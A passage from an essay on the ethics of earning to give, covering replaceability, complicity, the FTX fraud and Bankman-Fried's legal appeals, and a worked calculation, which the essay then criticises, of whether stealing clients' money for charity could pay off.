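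Pummer thinks giving to malaria charities is mostly like the first case, because people who sleep under nets get both the benefit and most of the risk. Controlling malaria probably also helps the economy of the whole region, so neighbours who bear the other risks get some benefit too. This is a convincing defence of the best charities, but it doesn't cover every charity an altruist might support, or the second way a donor might harm people, through their job.

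### Someone else would do it anyway

Suppose a tobacco company offers you a marketing job. Your campaigns will cause five deaths a year, and your donations will save ten people. If we count the deaths as yours, the case looks uncomfortably like Transplant, since you harm some people to save a larger number. But if you refuse, an equally good marketer will take the job, and the five will die anyway. On the replaceability argument, taking the job therefore saves ten lives without adding any deaths.

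Usually the numbers aren't quite so favourable. Tomasik notes that entering a profession increases the supply of labour, which lowers wages slightly and lets employers hire a few more people. If your arrival adds a tenth of a marketer to the industry, you cause half a death a year. He concludes that replaceability makes it easier to justify working for a mildly harmful employer, but that one should presumably still avoid the worst industries.

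MacAskill applied the argument to careers he called morally controversial, such as trading in wheat in ways that might raise the price of food. He did not extend it to "reprehensible" careers, such as those of a hit man, a drug dealer, a child trafficker or a concentration camp guard. *If you want to do the most good*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, argues that he cannot justify stopping there, because if it is enough that somebody equally qualified would otherwise do the job and give less away, then no job is off limits, including dropping a nuclear bomb.

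She considers two of MacAskill's reasons for ruling out reprehensible careers. The first is that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work. The critic answers that people who do terrible things usually think of themselves as good. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, built houses and schools, and probably saw himself as a national hero. The second is that a reprehensible career would damage the altruist's ability to persuade others to give. But people in parts of Mexico and Colombia admire drug dealers, and few people admired bankers after the financial crisis of 2008. Neither reason explains why it is wrong to be a hit man, which has little to do with reputation.

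In the comments, Chappell suggests a better distinction between a hit man, whose job consists of violating people's rights, and a law-abiding banker, who may at most contribute indirectly to harm that we might better blame on the whole system. The critic replies with an example of ten hit men who each give their victim a dose of poison too small to kill him. Together the doses are fatal, but none of the ten makes the difference. This is a good objection to the view that you can be blamed only for harm that is entirely your doing. It is weaker against Chappell's distinction, because all ten intend the man's death, while the wheat trader doesn't intend anyone to go hungry.

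### Complicity

The ten poisoners suggest a deeper problem with replaceability. A getaway driver can't defend himself by proving that the gang had another driver ready. If replaceability were an excuse, each murder would be less wrong when more murderers were for hire. If two hit men were equally willing to kill a witness, the one who killed her could say that the other would have done it, and neither would have done anything wrong.

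The American philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in his book Complicity (2000) that we are accountable for the wrongs we intentionally take part in, whether or not our own contribution makes a difference. On this view, the tobacco marketer shares responsibility for the five deaths even if the company would have caused them without her.

A related objection concerns the agent's integrity more than the victims. Bernard Williams, in the 1973 book he wrote with Smart, imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a young family. An older colleague can get him a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research much more zealously. A utilitarian will probably say that George should obviously take it. Williams objected that utilitarians attack George's integrity by treating his deepest commitments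 as one more item to weigh, though he didn't claim that taking the job was certainly wrong. MacAskill's 2014 paper discusses harm-based and integrity-based objections to morally controversial careers.

George's case is harder than the marketer's because he would slow the research down. Oskar Schindler ran a factory that supplied the German army, joined the Nazi party, and saved about 1,200 Jews by employing them. Hardly anyone thinks he should have refused to work with the regime. But Schindler protected the people the regime was trying to kill, whereas the marketer saves children in Africa and does nothing for the smokers. They could fairly ask why her donations should make them feel better about the harm she does them.

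The replaceability argument is therefore more convincing for charity jobs than for harmful ones. Alice is deciding how to help most when she leaves the advocacy job to the next applicant, and nobody can complain if she helps in some other way. But the marketer who accepts the tobacco job needs to know what she may do to smokers, and the fact that another marketer would take the job hardly seems to answer that.

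80,000 Hours now advises people against seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. It argues that people tend to underestimate the harm, that the work can damage their character and reputation, and that it may simply be wrong to do harm for the sake of a greater good. It also says there is almost always a well-paid job that does no serious harm. This is perhaps the most useful reason in practice, since someone who can succeed as a drug dealer's accountant can usually succeed as an accountant for a legitimate business. Chappell similarly says that we have reason to prefer better-paying careers "from among our permissible options", and he regards hit men and Robin Hood as distractions from that basic idea. They are distractions for most people choosing a career, but they became more relevant in November 2022, when FTX collapsed, exposing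 fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been earning to give.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and told him about earning to give. Bankman-Fried joined a trading firm, gave away about half of his salary, and later founded the cryptocurrency trading company Alameda Research and the exchange FTX. He was a billionaire before he was thirty and became the best-known example of earning to give. In 2022 his philanthropic fund committed about $160 million, much of it to projects that effective altruists favoured.

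Customers deposited money with FTX to trade. Bankman-Fried told them it was safe while he transferred billions of dollars of it for his own use and falsified records to hide this. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to sentencing figures in Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). A year later a New York jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison (Washington Examiner, *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2026) and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

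Kaplan refused Bankman-Fried a new trial in April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026). On 12 June a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture. He has applied to President Trump for a pardon, and in September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he wants the justices to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in fraud prosecutions, and whether the "crushing fine" is constitutional.

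Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that FTX had always had enough assets to cover its debts. Some of his investments became very valuable, especially a stake in the AI company Anthropic, and they helped to repay customers. White reports in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that the court called any later rise in value "irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud". A person commits fraud by using a serious lie to get someone's money, even if he expects everyone to profit. The law therefore treats customers as having a claim over what happens to their money. They had a complaint from the moment he spent it, as you would if someone broke open your box on the porch to place a bet and returned the contents the next day.

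It is less clear that Bankman-Fried was stealing to give. The appeals court said he used FTX as a "personal piggy bank" and spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments. Only a small part of the missing billions went to charity. He has never admitted to calculating that fraud was worth it.

### What he said about risk and rules

Bankman-Fried's public remarks made people suspect that he might have done so. An ordinary person should be cautious with money, because a second billion dollars would improve their life much less than the first. Bankman-Fried argued that a donor has much less reason for caution, since the second billion can save nearly as many lives as the first, and that a donor should therefore accept almost any bet that is favourable on average.

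In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, and whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so after ten rounds it is about 1.22. But the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about one in 840. Cowen pointed out that someone who kept playing would almost certainly end up with nothing, and Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

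One can admire the consistency and still see this as a reason to doubt the principle. In any case, a donor's willingness to lose his own fortune does not show that he may bet other people's savings. The customers had not agreed to any bet, and most of them would have been left with the losses if it had failed.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think that rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. She said he thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would produce the most utility. This is stronger evidence than the interview, though it comes from a witness who hoped for a lighter sentence. But when the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him just after the collapse whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, he agreed that a lot of it had been. Ellison's testimony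 suggests that his utilitarian beliefs contributed to the fraud, while his reply to Piper suggests that he did not sincerely hold many of the views he professed, and both explanations may be partly true.

Leading effective altruists condemned the fraud quickly. MacAskill wrote within days that anyone who had deceived customers in this way had entirely abandoned the movement's principles. He quoted his book What We Owe the Future, which says that calculations that seem to justify doing harm for good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm may be wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had warned that a movement devoted to maximizing something risked producing people who would sacrifice everything else to it.

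In 2024 MacAskill wrote that he doubted a careful calculation explained what Bankman-Fried did. He cited research on white-collar criminals, who seldom weigh costs and benefits beforehand. He may well be right about FTX, but that doesn't settle what a person should do if she does calculate carefully.

### Calculating whether to steal

Mia gives $100,000 a year to charity and plans to continue for another twenty years. She could move some of her clients' money to a malaria charity. Let S be the sum, p the chance that somebody finds out, and w the clients' loss as a share of the good the charity would do with the same money. If w is 0.1, losing a dollar hurts a client a tenth as much as the dollar would help the charity's patients.

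If nobody finds out, the charity gains S and the clients lose w × S. If somebody does, the charity has to return the money. (After FTX collapsed, the charity behind several effective altruist organisations agreed to hand back about $27 million.) Future donations worth L will also disappear, made up of Mia's own $2 million and whatever other donors withhold after the scandal. In money that the charity could have spent, the expected gain is

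(1 − p) × S × (1 − w) − p × L.

The figures below are invented, except for the cost of saving a life. Suppose first that Mia steals $1 million, w is 0.1, the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, and the scandal would cost charities $10 million on top of her own donations. The first term is 0.95 × $1 million × 0.9, or $855,000. The second is 0.05 × $12 million, or $600,000. The theft gains $255,000 on average, enough to save about 46 people at $5,500 a life.

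| What changes | S | w | p | L | Expected gain | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1m | 0.1 | 5% | $12m | $255,000 | 46 saved |
| Discovery is twice as likely | $1m | 0.1 | 10% | $12m | −$390,000 | 71 lost |
| Same, but nobody would blame charities | $1m | 0.1 | 10% | $2m | $610,000 | 111 saved |
| Starting case, but the clients are ordinary savers | $1m | 0.5 | 5% | $12m | −$125,000 | 23 lost |
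| Ten times as much money | $10m | 0.1 | 10% | $12m | $6.9m | 1,255 saved |
| Same, with a much larger scandal | $10m | 0.1 | 10% | $100m | −$1.9m | 345 lost |

In the starting case, the theft is worth it only if the chance of discovery is below about 7 per cent. Mia is unlikely to know her chance of discovery that precisely, and she has a strong motive to underestimate it. Suppose she estimates 5 per cent but admits a one-in-five chance that the real figure is 30 per cent. Her overall estimate should then be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent. That moves her from the first row to the second, and from saving 46 people to losing 71.

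Utilitarians who condemn stealing to give usually argue that it can easily go wrong. *Consequentialism does not endorse frauding-to-give*, a forum post written after the FTX collapse, lists four risks. The thief may have to forfeit the money before she can donate it, she may lose the chance to do good later, she may have miscalculated, and the discovery of her crime may harm the movement she belongs to. The post also offers a clever reply to anyone who refuses to consider distant effects. If Mia may ignore indirect consequences, she must also ignore the lives that the charity will later save, which leaves only the theft. But this works only against a very crude opponent, since the donation is the whole point of Mia's plan and she is unlikely to overlook it.

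A reader of the post thought it missed the main danger. The reader argued that someone who judges every act by its results can avoid doing harm only by remembering to calculate and then calculating correctly, whereas someone with a rule against fraud only has to remember the rule. The reader added that very few people are committed utilitarians, yet one of them was apparently responsible for one of the ten largest frauds in history. We can't tell from one case how often utilitarians commit fraud. But the point about rules doesn't depend on that case, and it gives utilitarians a reason to treat honesty at work as settled, in line with Hare's two levels of moral thinking.

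Critics object to the formula whatever numbers we put into it. The clients appear only in w, the welfare they would lose. If the client is a billionaire who will never notice, w is close to zero, and it makes no difference to the result that Mia lied to him and took his money. Yet his complaint would be the same in every row of the table. It would sound strange for Mia to tell him that she had wronged him if the chance of discovery was 10 per cent but not if it was 5.

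The problem is worse in the third row, where Mia's theft goes from wrong to right because she has hidden her connection to charity more thoroughly. The better she is at deceiving people, the easier it is for her to justify deceiving them. A utilitarian can reply that many decisions depend on the odds, and that a surgeon rightly refuses an operation with a 10 per cent death rate that she would perform at 5 per cent. But the surgeon's patient has agreed to the risk and takes it for his own benefit. Mia's clients would bear the risk for other people's benefit, and her plan works only if they never have the chance to refuse.

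In the fifth row, a theft of $10 million saves more than a thousand people, and only the size of the scandal can turn that into a net loss. Anyone whose objection to the theft rests on the scandal has to believe that larger thefts cause larger scandals. This was true of FTX, but it need not always be. A threshold deontologist who allows theft to save 1,000 lives would also have to approve of the theft in the fifth row, so believing in constraints doesn't guarantee a different verdict. Under constraints, though, Mia has to show much more than a net benefit.

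### Earning to give in 2025 and 2026

Earning to give has survived as a more modest idea. 80,000 Hours still listed it in 2026 among its "other top paths", with journalism and founding new organisations, after a long list of careers that mostly concern AI. About 10,000 people have pledged through the charity Giving What We Can to donate at least a tenth of their income for the rest of their lives. Many of them have ordinary jobs that they did not choose for the money.

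People who earn to give can still save lives, although very large donors have made them look less necessary. Chappell notes that Open Philanthropy, which gives away most of the fortune of a Facebook co-founder and his wife, planned to give $350 million to GiveWell's recommended charities for 2022, as much as 7,000 people giving $50,000 each that year. But malaria charities can still use more money, and a child saved by an individual donor gains as much as one saved by a billionaire. So the case for earning to give is strongest for causes that can easily expand with more money, and weaker for causes that are short of people who know what to do.

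Chappell also worries about the critics' influence. He writes that if you talk someone out of a career that would have let them give an extra $50,000 a year, you are causally responsible for about ten deaths a year. Someone who distinguishes doing harm from allowing it will dispute part of this, because the critic has not killed the ten and the person she persuaded was free to ignore her. But if her argument was a bad one, ten more people still die every year because of it, and she would have to admit that this is a serious reason to be careful about which arguments she uses. For example, an objection to fraud is not a reason to discourage a dentist from giving away a third of her income.
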